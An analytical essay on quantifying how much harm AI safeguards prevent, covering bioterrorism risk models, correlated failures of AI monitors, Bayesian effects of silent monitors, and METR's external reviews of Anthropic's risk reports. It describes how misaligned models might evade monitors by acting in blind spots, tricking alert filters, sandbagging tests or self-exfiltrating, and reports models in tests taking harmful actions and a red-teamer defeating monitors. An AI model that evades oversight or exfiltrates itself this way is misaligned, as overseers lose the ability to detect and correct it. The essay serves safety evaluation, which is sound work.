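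### No catastrophes to calibrate on

Frontier models don't regularly contribute to catastrophes, so analysts can't compare the damage with and without safeguards. A long period without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the safeguards work. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90% in the first case and 95% in the second.

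Data on smaller attacks aren't a good substitute for data on a pandemic, which would be a very different kind of event. According to figures in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, mostly with agents such as anthrax and ricin.

Even the harm without safeguards is hard to estimate. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that uncertain biological data, variation between environments and the role of tacit knowledge in laboratory work make it difficult to quantify how much AI improves anyone's biological capabilities or to set a credible baseline. Analysts therefore have to model the harm, as in two published examples.

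### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues convert the effort of red-teamers into an estimate of risk. Their hypothetical developer works through five steps:

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Red-teamers try to get answers from the guarded model, and the developer records how long this takes. It grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's answer).
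3. A separate test estimates how much time account bans would cost an attacker, and the developer adds this to the total.
4. Experts estimate how many novices attempt an attack each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success would do.
5. The developer combines these estimates to calculate the risk.

The annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) is the distribution of the time that attackers invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards change only p(t). If an attacker can make Q requests per day to an unguarded model, r requests take him r/Q days. If evading the safeguards adds E(r) days, then

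p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In other words, he reaches the same chance of success, but later. The harm that the model adds is the risk with the model minus the risk without any AI, so the unmitigated fraction is

u = (R_guarded − R_no AI) / (R_unguarded − R_no AI)

Suppose each month of work raises an attacker's chance of success by 1 percentage point with an unguarded model and by 0.1 points without AI. If evasion doubles the time needed for every answer, a month of work adds 0.5 points, and u is (0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.44. If evasion makes every answer take ten times as long, a month adds only 0.1 points. The model then gives the attacker no advantage, so u is 0, even though he could eventually get every answer he wanted.

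Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative.

| Assumption | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks of work | Fairly well: experts expect an attack to take weeks or months |
| The number of attempts a year is fixed | Weakly: a more helpful model may attract more attackers |
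| Attempts are independent of each other | Weakly: a public jailbreak would help many attackers at once |
| AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes | Weakly: a model might also help someone find a deadlier pathogen |
| Attackers ask a guarded model the same questions in the same order | Doubtful: they could ask it only the questions that get through and look elsewhere for the rest |
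| Attackers gain nothing from exceeding a fixed number of requests a day | Plausible for slow laboratory work, less so for planning |

The model also depends on the red team being at least as good as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues would hire people for their skill at evasion, pay them well for success and make sure they own no shares in the developer. They would also give the team whatever a novice attacker could get, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. A developer can verify these conditions more easily than it can verify how many people want to start a pandemic.

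A developer can use the model to estimate what would happen if the safeguards suddenly failed. Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a universal jailbreak and found that the risk took about three months to pass the acceptable limit, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. In that simulation, a developer that responded within a month would be fast enough. But the three-month figure comes from example values, and they describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

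### From a capability test to expected deaths

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts with what a model without safeguards enables people to do. It multiplies six factors to estimate expected deaths, with separate estimates for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, other science and engineering graduates, and everyone else.

| Factor | Evidence, according to the paper | Could safeguards on a model change it? |
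|---|---|---|
| People with the relevant education and enough money | Good: direct statistics | No |
| Chance of making the virus in a laboratory | Poor: experts disagree, though trials may help | Yes |
| Chance of overcoming practical obstacles, such as detection | Moderate: no direct data | Yes |
| Chance that a person tries in a given year | Poor: experts disagree | Perhaps, by discouraging attempts |
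| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | Poor: no public estimates | Yes, if the model would help find a suitable virus |
| Deaths if an epidemic starts | Good for natural epidemics, but no deliberate one has occurred | Yes, for the same reason |

Risk does not rise in proportion to a test result. In the paper's main scenario, AI increases the number of people able to make a known virus elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected an even weaker link. They associated a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

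Multiplying average success rates can also mislead. Someone who succeeds at difficult laboratory work is probably more capable or persistent than average, and so more likely to overcome the practical obstacles too. The paper adjusts its estimates by judgement to allow for this. This keeps the model simple, but a reader can't easily tell how much difference the adjustment makes.

The paper's risk model has no factor for AI safeguards, and its estimates are explicitly for risk before mitigation. Adding such a factor shows how much the result can depend on deterrence. The paper assumes that graduates without a biology doctorate would try twice as often if AI greatly improved their chances. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards remove 90% of the improvement in laboratory success. With the paper's central values, u is about 0.05 if attempts fall back to their original number. If people keep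 trying as often as they would with an AI that had no safeguards, u is about 0.14, because some of the extra attempts would succeed even without much help from AI.

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model, and the paper describes their estimates as broadly similar to its own. The agreement is weaker on the harm that AI adds, and u is a fraction of that added harm. The paper's estimate rises by 12,000 expected deaths a year, while the median expert's rises by 2,000 (from 5,000 to 7,000). A larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, found a clearer effect. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities.

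Both models rely heavily on this kind of judgement. Clymer and colleagues offer "expert assessment" as the evidence for their assumptions and for the values they would put into the formula. But in a Forecasting Research Institute study, superforecasters predicted the results of a laboratory trial better than experts in biosecurity or virology did. More trials could improve the estimates of laboratory success, and more red-teaming could improve the estimates of evasion time, but neither would show how many people will attempt an attack or how soon they will give up.

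## Can the effects of several safeguards be multiplied?

Developers use several safeguards because they don't expect any one of them to stop every attack. An attack that gets past one still has to get past the others. Engineers call this defence in depth. The standard example is a nuclear power station, where radioactive material would have to escape the fuel rods, the reactor vessel and the containment building to reach the public.

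Suppose that a dangerous action has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. These rates alone don't determine how often all three fail together. That could be anywhere from zero, if one safeguard always catches what another misses, to 10%, if the same tenth of attacks beats all three. A developer who simply multiplies the rates would get 0.1%, and could arrive at a tiny unmitigated fraction, u, from three mediocre safeguards without evidence of how often they fail together.

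### When multiplication works

The chance that three safeguards all fail is

P(all fail) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails | 1 failed) × P(3 fails | 1 and 2 failed)

This is always true, but multiplying the three separate rates gives the same answer only if the safeguards are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that another fails.

To estimate how much protection a second safeguard adds, a developer therefore needs its failure rate on attacks that have already beaten the first. That rate can be much higher than its failure rate on attacks in general. In the sample from Anthropic's 2025 bug bounty, ordinary safety training stopped only about one in eight of the attempts that would otherwise have worked, presumably because participants had written them to get past it. A developer that measured how often the model failed to refuse plainly worded requests, and multiplied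 that rate by the classifiers' failure rate, would have overestimated the combined protection.

(Dependence can also help. If a developer trains a classifier specifically on attacks that refusal training misses, the two may fail together less often than the simple product suggests. That needs testing too.)

### Which safeguards earn credit

Chemical engineers multiply the effects of safeguards under strict rules, using a method called layer-of-protection analysis. For one accident scenario at a time, they estimate how often the starting event occurs and multiply that frequency by the chance that each protective layer fails when needed. A safeguard counts as a layer only if it can prevent the accident by itself and is independent of the starting event and of every other credited layer. It must also be possible to check, through tests and records, that the safeguard works as well as claimed.

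Suppose a tank has one sensor that controls the inflow and triggers an alarm when the level gets too high. If the sensor sticks, the tank overfills and the alarm doesn't sound. The alarm protects against other faults, but it can't be counted as a safeguard in a scenario that starts with a stuck sensor.

An AI developer could do the same for each route to catastrophe. The table uses self-exfiltration as an example. The facts about Anthropic's safeguards come mostly from thezvi's account of the August report, and the last column applies the engineers' conditions loosely.

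| Safeguard | What it depends on | Separate credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Correct configuration | Yes, if a configuration error would leave the other safeguards running |
| Blocking classifiers | Recognising the attempt | Doubtful, since Anthropic expects a model to be able to get round them when it counts |
| Automated code review | Claude Opus 4.8 | Not in addition to a monitor that uses the same model |
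| Offline monitors | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and the researchers who read the results | Little, because the weights may be gone before anyone reads the alert |
| Weight security | Limits on outgoing data and approval by two people | Probably, because it can work even if nobody suspects the model |

Five safeguards might therefore receive two or three credits. Anthropic would also have trouble meeting the condition about checking, since it doesn't retest its monitors' filters whenever it changes them.

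A safeguard that gets no credit in the calculation can still be useful. As thezvi rightly says of the blocking classifiers, every little bit helps. By design, the engineers' method leaves out some real protection, so it gives a cautious value of u rather than a best estimate.

### The beta factor

Engineers who assess nuclear risk often use a less drastic method. They still count the protection from each layer, but they estimate how many of that layer's failures have a cause that would also disable the other layers. Such a common-cause failure happened at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, when one tsunami knocked out nearly all of the plant's backup power.

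The beta factor, β, is the share of a layer's failures that come from a shared cause. If there are k layers and each fails with probability q, then

P(all fail) ≈ ((1 − β) × q)ᵏ + β × q

The first term is the chance that separate failures happen to coincide, and the second is the chance of a shared failure. With three layers that each fail 10% of the time, and a tenth of failures shared, the result is

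0.09³ + 0.01 ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1%. That is eleven times the 0.1% for independent layers, and the shared cause accounts for more than nine tenths of it.

| Layers, each failing 10% of the time | Independent | A tenth of failures shared | Three tenths shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Once a tenth of failures are shared, adding a fourth layer barely lowers the combined failure rate. Halving the shared failures of the first three layers would lower it from 1.1% to about 0.6%. So a developer with several safeguards may gain more by finding out what they have in common than by adding another.

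The formula suits pumps and generators better than AI safeguards. It assumes that a shared cause disables every layer, but a real one might disable only two out of three. Engineers can also estimate β from operating records, while AI developers have few such records. Most importantly, an attacker or a misaligned model may search for the one weakness that defeats every layer, so a value of β taken from accidental failures would probably be too low.

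### What AI safeguards have in common

Anthropic's monitors and its automated code reviewer are all Claude models. thezvi infers from the report that people no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews. If Opus 4.8 misses a flaw when it reviews code, it may also miss that flaw when it monitors the agent that wrote the code. Using Opus 4.6 for the other monitor adds some variety, though probably less than a model from another developer would. Anthropic also used Claude to search old transcripts for missed incidents, so that search could have missed the same problems.

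AI monitors might even be misaligned in the same way as the models they monitor. IBTimes UK reports that, according to Anthropic's October share filing, AI systems assigned to assess other models have shown misaligned behaviour. This is a reason not to assume that an AI monitor is neutral, though it doesn't mean these systems hid misbehaviour by the models they assessed.

A single configuration error can also remove several safeguards at once, even if they look like separate layers on a diagram. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, one flag turned off both the blocking classifiers and the logging that might have shown that they were off.

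All four break-ins during cybersecurity tests also originated in one partner's misconfigured environments. Anthropic explains that the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. That left the environments' isolation and the models' own restraint as almost the only protections, and both failed. In Anthropic's view, the incidents reflect a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

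These failures may not have been independent. A model that relied on the description of its task as a simulation had less reason to hold back, and the misconfiguration made that description false. An analyst could have missed this connection by measuring how often restraint failed in properly isolated tests, separately measuring how often isolation failed, and multiplying the two rates.

Safeguards that raise an alert also depend on the people who read it. Both of Anthropic's offline monitors pass their most worrying results to the same group of researchers, who review roughly 50 records of agents' work a week by hand, according to thezvi. If those researchers have come to see a kind of behaviour as normal, having two monitors flag it doesn't help. A burst of alerts could also delay the response to all of them.

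Strong covert capabilities would be the most serious shared cause of failure, because a model that had them could undermine tests, monitors and human review together. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a researcher standing in for an AI model defeated Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Until Anthropic can rule out strong covert capabilities, an analyst can't treat these safeguards as independent.

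### Repeated attempts in Claim 5

The main argument for Claim 5 has four steps, leading from repeated attempts to detection and response. Dependence between the steps isn't much of a problem. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is about 81% if they are independent and at least 80% however they are related. It could be as high as 95% if the steps are either all right or all wrong.

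The trouble is in treating repeated attempts as separate chances of detection. Suppose that Anthropic has a 10% chance of catching each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it misses all 50 is about 0.5%. Now add a 10% credence that the model knows where the monitors aren't looking and acts only there. The chance that Anthropic misses all 50 rises to

0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 ≈ 0.105

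which is about 20 times as high. Even with 500 attempts it would still be 10%.

The filter that decides which flags reach a person has the same problem. thezvi reports that it cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but also discarded most of the real alarms in two cases. He thinks this is probably fine if the losses are more or less random. He is much more worried that they follow a pattern, or that a model could trick the filter.

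Suppose the filter keeps 40% of real cases and the first stage has flagged ten attempts by the same model. If the filter discards cases at random, there is a 99% chance that at least one attempt reaches a researcher. But it might keep every case of some kinds of behaviour and discard every case of others. If all ten attempts are of the same kind, the chance is then 40%. Both filters would score 40% in a test that mixed all the kinds together.

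The number of attempts may depend on how easily the model can avoid detection. thezvi expects a capable model to hold back when a failed attempt would reveal what it is, and to act when it has very strong evidence of success or is about to lose the chance. Anthropic would then see few or no attempts until the model could make one that was hard to catch. Anthropic lists a related limitation, that capabilities and propensities relevant to the assessment might change suddenly with scale.

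One remedy, proposed by thezvi, is to check outputs at random, giving even those that look harmless a small chance of being selected, so that no output is certain to go unchecked. Anthropic already samples 0.02% of all traffic, though not consistently. At that rate, a model would have to make about 3,500 attempts before there was an even chance that the sample included one. A higher rate would cost more but would make the repeated-attempts argument much stronger, provided the monitor recognised the attempts it sampled.

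### What silence implies about the monitors

The factors p and u can also depend on each other because of something about the model, such as its ability to tell when it is being tested. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic considers this a threat both to its alignment tests and to its confidence that models can't exploit gaps in monitoring. If models recognise tests more often than the company believes, p and u are both higher than they look. A misaligned model might also deceive the developer into monitoring it less by underperforming on a test of dangerous capabilities.

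But p and u would be linked even if no model ever tried to deceive anyone. When monitors have found no misalignment, the developer has reason to lower p. If the model is misaligned anyway, though, the monitors have already missed it and are probably worse than the developer thought. The formula should therefore use the value of u for a world in which misalignment exists and nobody has noticed it.

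Suppose a developer has 80% credence that its monitors are good and 20% credence that they are weak. Over some period, good monitors would miss a misaligned model 5% of the time and weak ones 80% of the time. To keep things simple, assume that the safeguards prevent all of the harm if the monitors catch the model and none of it if they don't. Before the developer has any results,

u = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.20

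The period then passes without a detection. If the model is misaligned, the monitors were either good and unlucky (0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04) or weak (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). The chance that they are weak is now 0.16 / 0.20, or 80%, so for the next period

u = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.65

A developer that lowered p because of the silence but left u at 0.20 would understate the risk by a factor of about three.

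The absence of alarms is still evidence that the model is aligned, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that the developer initially thought there was a 10% chance the model was misaligned, and that the monitors never raise a false alarm.

| Silent periods | p | u if the model is misaligned | p × u | p × 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.20 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.65 | 1.4% | 0.43% |
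| 2 | 1.4% | 0.79 | 1.1% | 0.28% |
| 5 | 0.72% | 0.80 | 0.58% | 0.14% |
| 10 | 0.24% | 0.80 | 0.19% | 0.05% |

The first silent period cuts p by more than three quarters but the product of p and u by only about 30%. The risk keeps falling with further silent periods, because even weak monitors would eventually have caught something.

If weak monitors missed everything, as they might if a model had strong covert capabilities, the product would start at 2.4% and could never fall below about 2.2%. In that case, years without a detection would be almost worthless as evidence.

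The same monitors should get a different u for each type of misalignment in Anthropic's assessment. If they have caught a problem, they are more likely to be good, and u falls to about 0.09. If pervasive misalignment has escaped them, u is 0.65, as above. The tests may never have produced the conditions that trigger context-dependent misalignment. If there was only a 1 in 10 chance that they did, finding no problem is weak evidence about the model or the monitors, so p falls only from 10% to 9.3% and u rises only from 0.20 to 0.21.

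This gives some support to Anthropic's choice of a weaker phrase for pervasive misalignment than for the other two types, but less to its use of the same phrase for known and context-dependent misalignment. If the trigger is that nobody is watching, u for context-dependent misalignment could be close to 1.

### The dispute over Claim 6

The same reasoning applies to Claim 6, that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". thezvi rejects this claim because he thinks Anthropic is unlikely to have mitigated something it hasn't detected. Anthropic bases the claim partly on Claim 1, that models lack strong covert capabilities, and relies more on such misalignment being improbable than on its own response. thezvi replies that Anthropic hasn't appreciated how wrong its picture of the world would have to be if such misalignment existed, though he grants that "somewhat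 likely" isn't a strong claim.

thezvi is right about the direction of the effect. If "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means that safeguards prevent more than half of the expected harm, u has to be below 0.5, but it is 0.65 in the worked example. For u to stay below 0.5 after one silent period, the developer would have had to start out more than 91% confident that its monitors were good.

Claim 1 is also a poor defence in this case, because pervasive misalignment that had escaped notice would be strong evidence against the claim. Suppose that Anthropic is 90% confident in Claim 1, and that pervasive misalignment would escape notice 2% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. If we assume that pervasive misalignment exists and has escaped notice, Anthropic's confidence in the claim should fall from 90% to about 23%.

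However, monitors that miss a misaligned model at first may still catch it later. Even the weak monitors in the example have a one-in-five chance of catching it in each period. If a catastrophe took ten more periods to develop and these chances were independent, the monitors would have an 89% chance of catching the model in time. This argument depends on the assumption of independence, which fails if the model has found a permanent blind spot.

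The reason nobody noticed the misalignment also matters. Staff might have seen the behaviour many times and dismissed it as the ordinary misbehaviour they already tolerate. Anthropic would then have records of it and could act quickly once somebody understood them. It would be much worse off if the model had left no trace, although both cases count as unknown misalignment.

Anthropic can probably best defend Claim 6 by pointing to the safeguards that don't require anyone to notice a problem. Limits on outgoing data and two-person approval could still stop a model from stealing its own weights even if every monitor had failed. They would do little against poisoned training data or months of poor safety research, because a model can do that damage through work it is allowed to do.

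## How can such an estimate be checked?

Anthropic's estimates of the unmitigated fraction, u, depend on logs, unpublished tests and knowledge of its own systems, so outsiders can do little to check them unless the company grants access. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments with that kind of access. It has agreed with every verdict but disputed many of the reasons, and most of its objections have been about the models rather than the safeguards.

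### What reviewers saw and what they accepted

| Subject and date of review | Private access | Did reviewers accept the verdict? | Did they accept the reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, one staff interview | Yes | Mostly |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Yes | In part |
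| Automated research by Opus 4.6, May 2026 | Survey questions, internal review, some results of internal monitoring | Yes | No |
| Novel weapons and Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | None | Yes | Mostly, with concerns about the small number of experts |
| Rogue agents inside four companies, May 2026 | Unreleased models, their raw reasoning, details of internal monitoring | METR reached its own verdict | Not applicable |

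METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows what access can add. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether they would say the same things, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published its review.

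METR's main objection in that review concerned the monitors. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad motive may be a simple task. A model could learn not to mention the motive without reasoning in words about whether to mention it, and a monitor that looks for suspicious reasoning would find nothing. METR thought this was unlikely for Opus 4.

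It also criticized Anthropic for not explaining how hard it would be to sabotage safety research or poison training data at the company. Models of that time could conceivably have done either without any precautions in place. If so, the conclusion about those two pathways depended on u more than Anthropic had made clear.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but it had more doubts than before about the reasons given. It was "uncertain" about the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Those tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR had caught the model cheating in 19 runs of its own tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5 (a rough comparison, because the set-ups differed). Anthropic also told METR privately that its experiments with secret side tasks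 had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This slightly reassured METR about that result but slightly worried it about the others, which might contain unnoticed mistakes.

METR listed only one of its objections in this review under mitigations, and considered it minor. The objection was that a message triggering misalignment in one copy of Claude might also trigger it in the monitors that read the message. METR's recommendations dealt more with safeguards than its objections did. It advised Anthropic to extend its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from 10% of use to nearly all of it, to use several different language models for important reviews, and to have people attack the review processes.

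METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was the most critical. METR accepted that the risk of Opus 4.6 catastrophically automating research was very low, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. For example, Anthropic had considered only full automation, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. METR's objections were about capability, since Anthropic's argument on this threat barely relied on safeguards.

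METR was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. It also gave some weight, in its sabotage verdict, to several weeks of public use without a major incident. The absence of incidents is reasonable evidence that residual risk (p × H × u) is low, but it doesn't show which factor is small, so METR's agreement is not a check on u. The evidence from public use also wouldn't have existed if METR had done the reviews before the model's release.

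The outside reviewers of Anthropic's determination on Mythos 5.1 used only public information. They agreed that the model probably couldn't substitute for the scarce experts needed to make a novel weapon. But they pointed out that the determination may have relied on fewer than ten experts, with just three judging the model's help with chemical weapons. They also suspected that one automated test had given the model too small a budget, and they were highly concerned that Anthropic had reported no third-party assessment. They did not comment on u, because the determination concerned what the model could do.

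The closest example of an outside judgement of safeguards is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined whether AI agents inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It considered the agents' means, motives and opportunity, meaning whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

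So METR does not think the safeguards of early 2026 could be relied on to prevent every small attempt. Reassurance again comes mainly from the agents' limited abilities, which would have kept an attempt small.

### Who chooses the reviewer and the question

A developer that rates its own safeguards has a financial interest in a low estimate of u, which can justify releasing a profitable model. This can bias the estimate even if nobody lies. Staff who built a monitor know about the attacks they designed it to stop, and they may find it hard to imagine others.

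Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the company's own experts draft each Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The policy requires a full external review only if the report both covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The company's executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the redactions go that far. Many employees see the unredacted version and can object, which provides some protection.

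Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. thezvi notes that the Trust didn't request one for the August report, and says that if he were the Trust, he would at least request one next time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he asks why a company would ever not want an external review. Anthropic answers that such reviews are high-stakes and experimental. thezvi replies that the company could simply do them, because a Risk Report doesn't delay a model's release.

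The Next Web reports that the Claude model's review of the August assessment opened with a disclosure of the model's own conflict of interest. That was the right way to begin, but the disclosure doesn't remove the conflict.

Anthropic's written rules for a full external review are fairly strict. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and their organisation should not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic for its income. They see everything except what the company is legally obliged or entitled to protect, and they can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. But their 30-day comment period may begin after the executives have approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report.

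In practice METR has worked under weaker terms, since Anthropic could veto its 2026 reviews. A veto can make the published reviews more favourable than the full set. Suppose a reviewer would endorse 6 assessments out of 10 and the developer vetoes half of the 4 critical reviews. Then 6 of the 8 published reviews are favourable, or 75% instead of 60%. Anthropic doesn't appear to have used its veto like this, since it let METR publish the finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared.

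The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no right to approve the publication, but each could withdraw without anyone being told. A reader therefore can't know whether another company took part and then withdrew. METR acknowledges that, because it depends on good relations with the companies, it also contested few redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between developers. The lack of comparisons is a real loss, because any argument about marginal risk depends on how one company's safeguards compare with another's.

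In 2026, several arrangements brought outsiders closer to the systems. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how the researcher who defeated Anthropic's monitors worked inside the company, imagining he was an evil Claude trying to start a rogue deployment without being caught. Under the White House Accord, OpenAI has also agreed to assessments by Apollo Research and METR.

An evaluator inside the company can test what a safeguard does. An auditor normally checks whether a company meets a standard, but no standard specifies how small u must be. An auditor could confirm that the monitors run wherever the developer says they run, which would have been valuable on Anthropic's contractor platforms, but would have no benchmark for judging whether they are good enough.

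### Making the estimate easier to check

Outsiders also need something definite to check. Developers could provide this in several ways, and they can combine them.

| Method | What it needs | What it has shown in use | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A range for u and a break-even value | An estimate of inherent risk and a limit on acceptable risk | Little, because developers publish almost no values | The developer can choose a convenient limit |
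| Structured expert elicitation | Separate answers to precise questions | Experts and forecasters often disagree widely about AI risk | Experts may share the same blind spot |
| A safety case with stated confidence | An argument divided into claims, each with a probability | METR's claim-by-claim ratings locate disagreements, though without numbers | Someone still has to judge each probability |
| A quantitative risk model | A value for every step from attempt to harm | Deterrence and persistence can matter as much as block rates | Data are missing for several steps |
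| Live tests with planted cases | Access to the running system and a supply of new cases | Tests on Anthropic's monitors found attacks that they almost always missed | Testers may overlook a whole platform |
| Conditions that force a revision | An event that people can observe and a deadline | Anthropic has such conditions for more capable models | The developer can rewrite them |

All of these require developers to describe their tests properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting them. Developers would disclose what an evaluation tests, how they ran it, and how the results affected their decisions. The standard begins with tests of chemical and biological capability, so a developer could follow it and still reveal little about its safeguards.

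If a developer gives a range and a break-even value, a reviewer can see which part of the estimate to check. Suppose the developer says that u is between 0.05 and 0.3 and that its verdict would change at 0.25. The reviewer can then focus on whether u could plausibly be above 0.25, rather than on whether it is 0.1 or 0.15. METR has asked Anthropic for a qualitative version of this information. In 2025 it wanted Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently. In March 2026 it complained that Anthropic never said how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals.

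### Asking experts

Anthropic's survey of its own staff, the main evidence for its verdict on automated research, shows how elicitation can go wrong. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they could all have chosen "unlikely", and the survey would have looked unanimous.

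The answers weren't unanimous at first. Three people said such a replacement was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five but not the others, and four then gave the lowest answer. The fifth never answered directly. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had nevertheless counted this person as a no, and expected the company to correct the report. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had read only summaries of the conversations. Participants were also told that the survey would help decide whether to rule out a higher risk level, and were asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

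A survey about safeguards could have all these faults. METR recommends using neutral wording, surveying more people, and either adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people give any percentage. It would also help to follow up with everyone, whatever their answer, and to collect the answers before people discuss them.

Nobody can score a forecast of u itself, since that would take a record of catastrophes. But forecasters can predict things that people will soon observe, such as whether a monitor will catch a planted case. One common measure is the Brier score, the average of

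(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that one expert gives each planted case a 95% chance of being caught, another gives it 70%, and the monitor catches 72 cases out of 100. The first expert scores about 0.25 and the second about 0.20. After enough rounds like this, a developer would have some reason to trust the second expert more about the parts of u that it can't measure. The reason is limited, because someone can be good at predicting a monitor and bad at predicting terrorists.

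### Confidence in each claim

METR agreed with the conclusion of the Opus 4.6 sabotage assessment, although it was uncertain about one of the four main claims. If a safety case stated its confidence explicitly, someone would have to explain how that uncertainty is compatible with accepting the conclusion.

Suppose that the conclusion requires all four claims, and that a reviewer is 95% sure of three and 60% sure of the other. The chance that all four are true is at most 60%, and about 51% if they are independent. Such a probability is far too small to support a risk rating of "very low". If the reviewer still accepts the rating, then either the doubtful claim isn't necessary or the reviewer is relying on evidence outside the argument. METR acknowledged relying partly on such evidence, but a developer's own staff may do so without noticing.

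Quantitative risk models extend this discipline to every step between an attempt and the damage. The model by Clymer and colleagues, for example, converts red-teamers' effort into expected harm. A reviewer can replace any value in such a model and recalculate the result. But one group of experts often supplies most of the values, and if that group is too optimistic about safeguards in general, its optimism will bias each step.

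### Testing the safeguards continuously

In its 2025 review, METR advised Anthropic to test its monitors on deliberately misaligned models or on incidents that people had found. METR considered testing them on its own collection of examples of model misbehaviour, but decided against it after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the examples didn't closely match what the monitors were meant to detect. Excluding them made for a fairer test, but a mismatch can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is monitoring.

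A single test soon goes out of date when a developer keeps changing its filters, but planting test cases regularly would reveal a decline. Suppose a monitor normally catches 90% of planted cases. Staff insert 20 new ones each week and investigate whenever the monitor misses six or more. If it is still working normally, they will investigate in only about 1% of weeks. If its detection rate has dropped to 60%, there is an 87% chance that they will investigate in the first week.

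The test cases have to be new, and the people who improve the monitor must not see them. METR recommends that Anthropic reserve some of its alignment tests and never use them to guide improvements. Otherwise, a rising score may show only that the company has fixed the specific problems the test covers.

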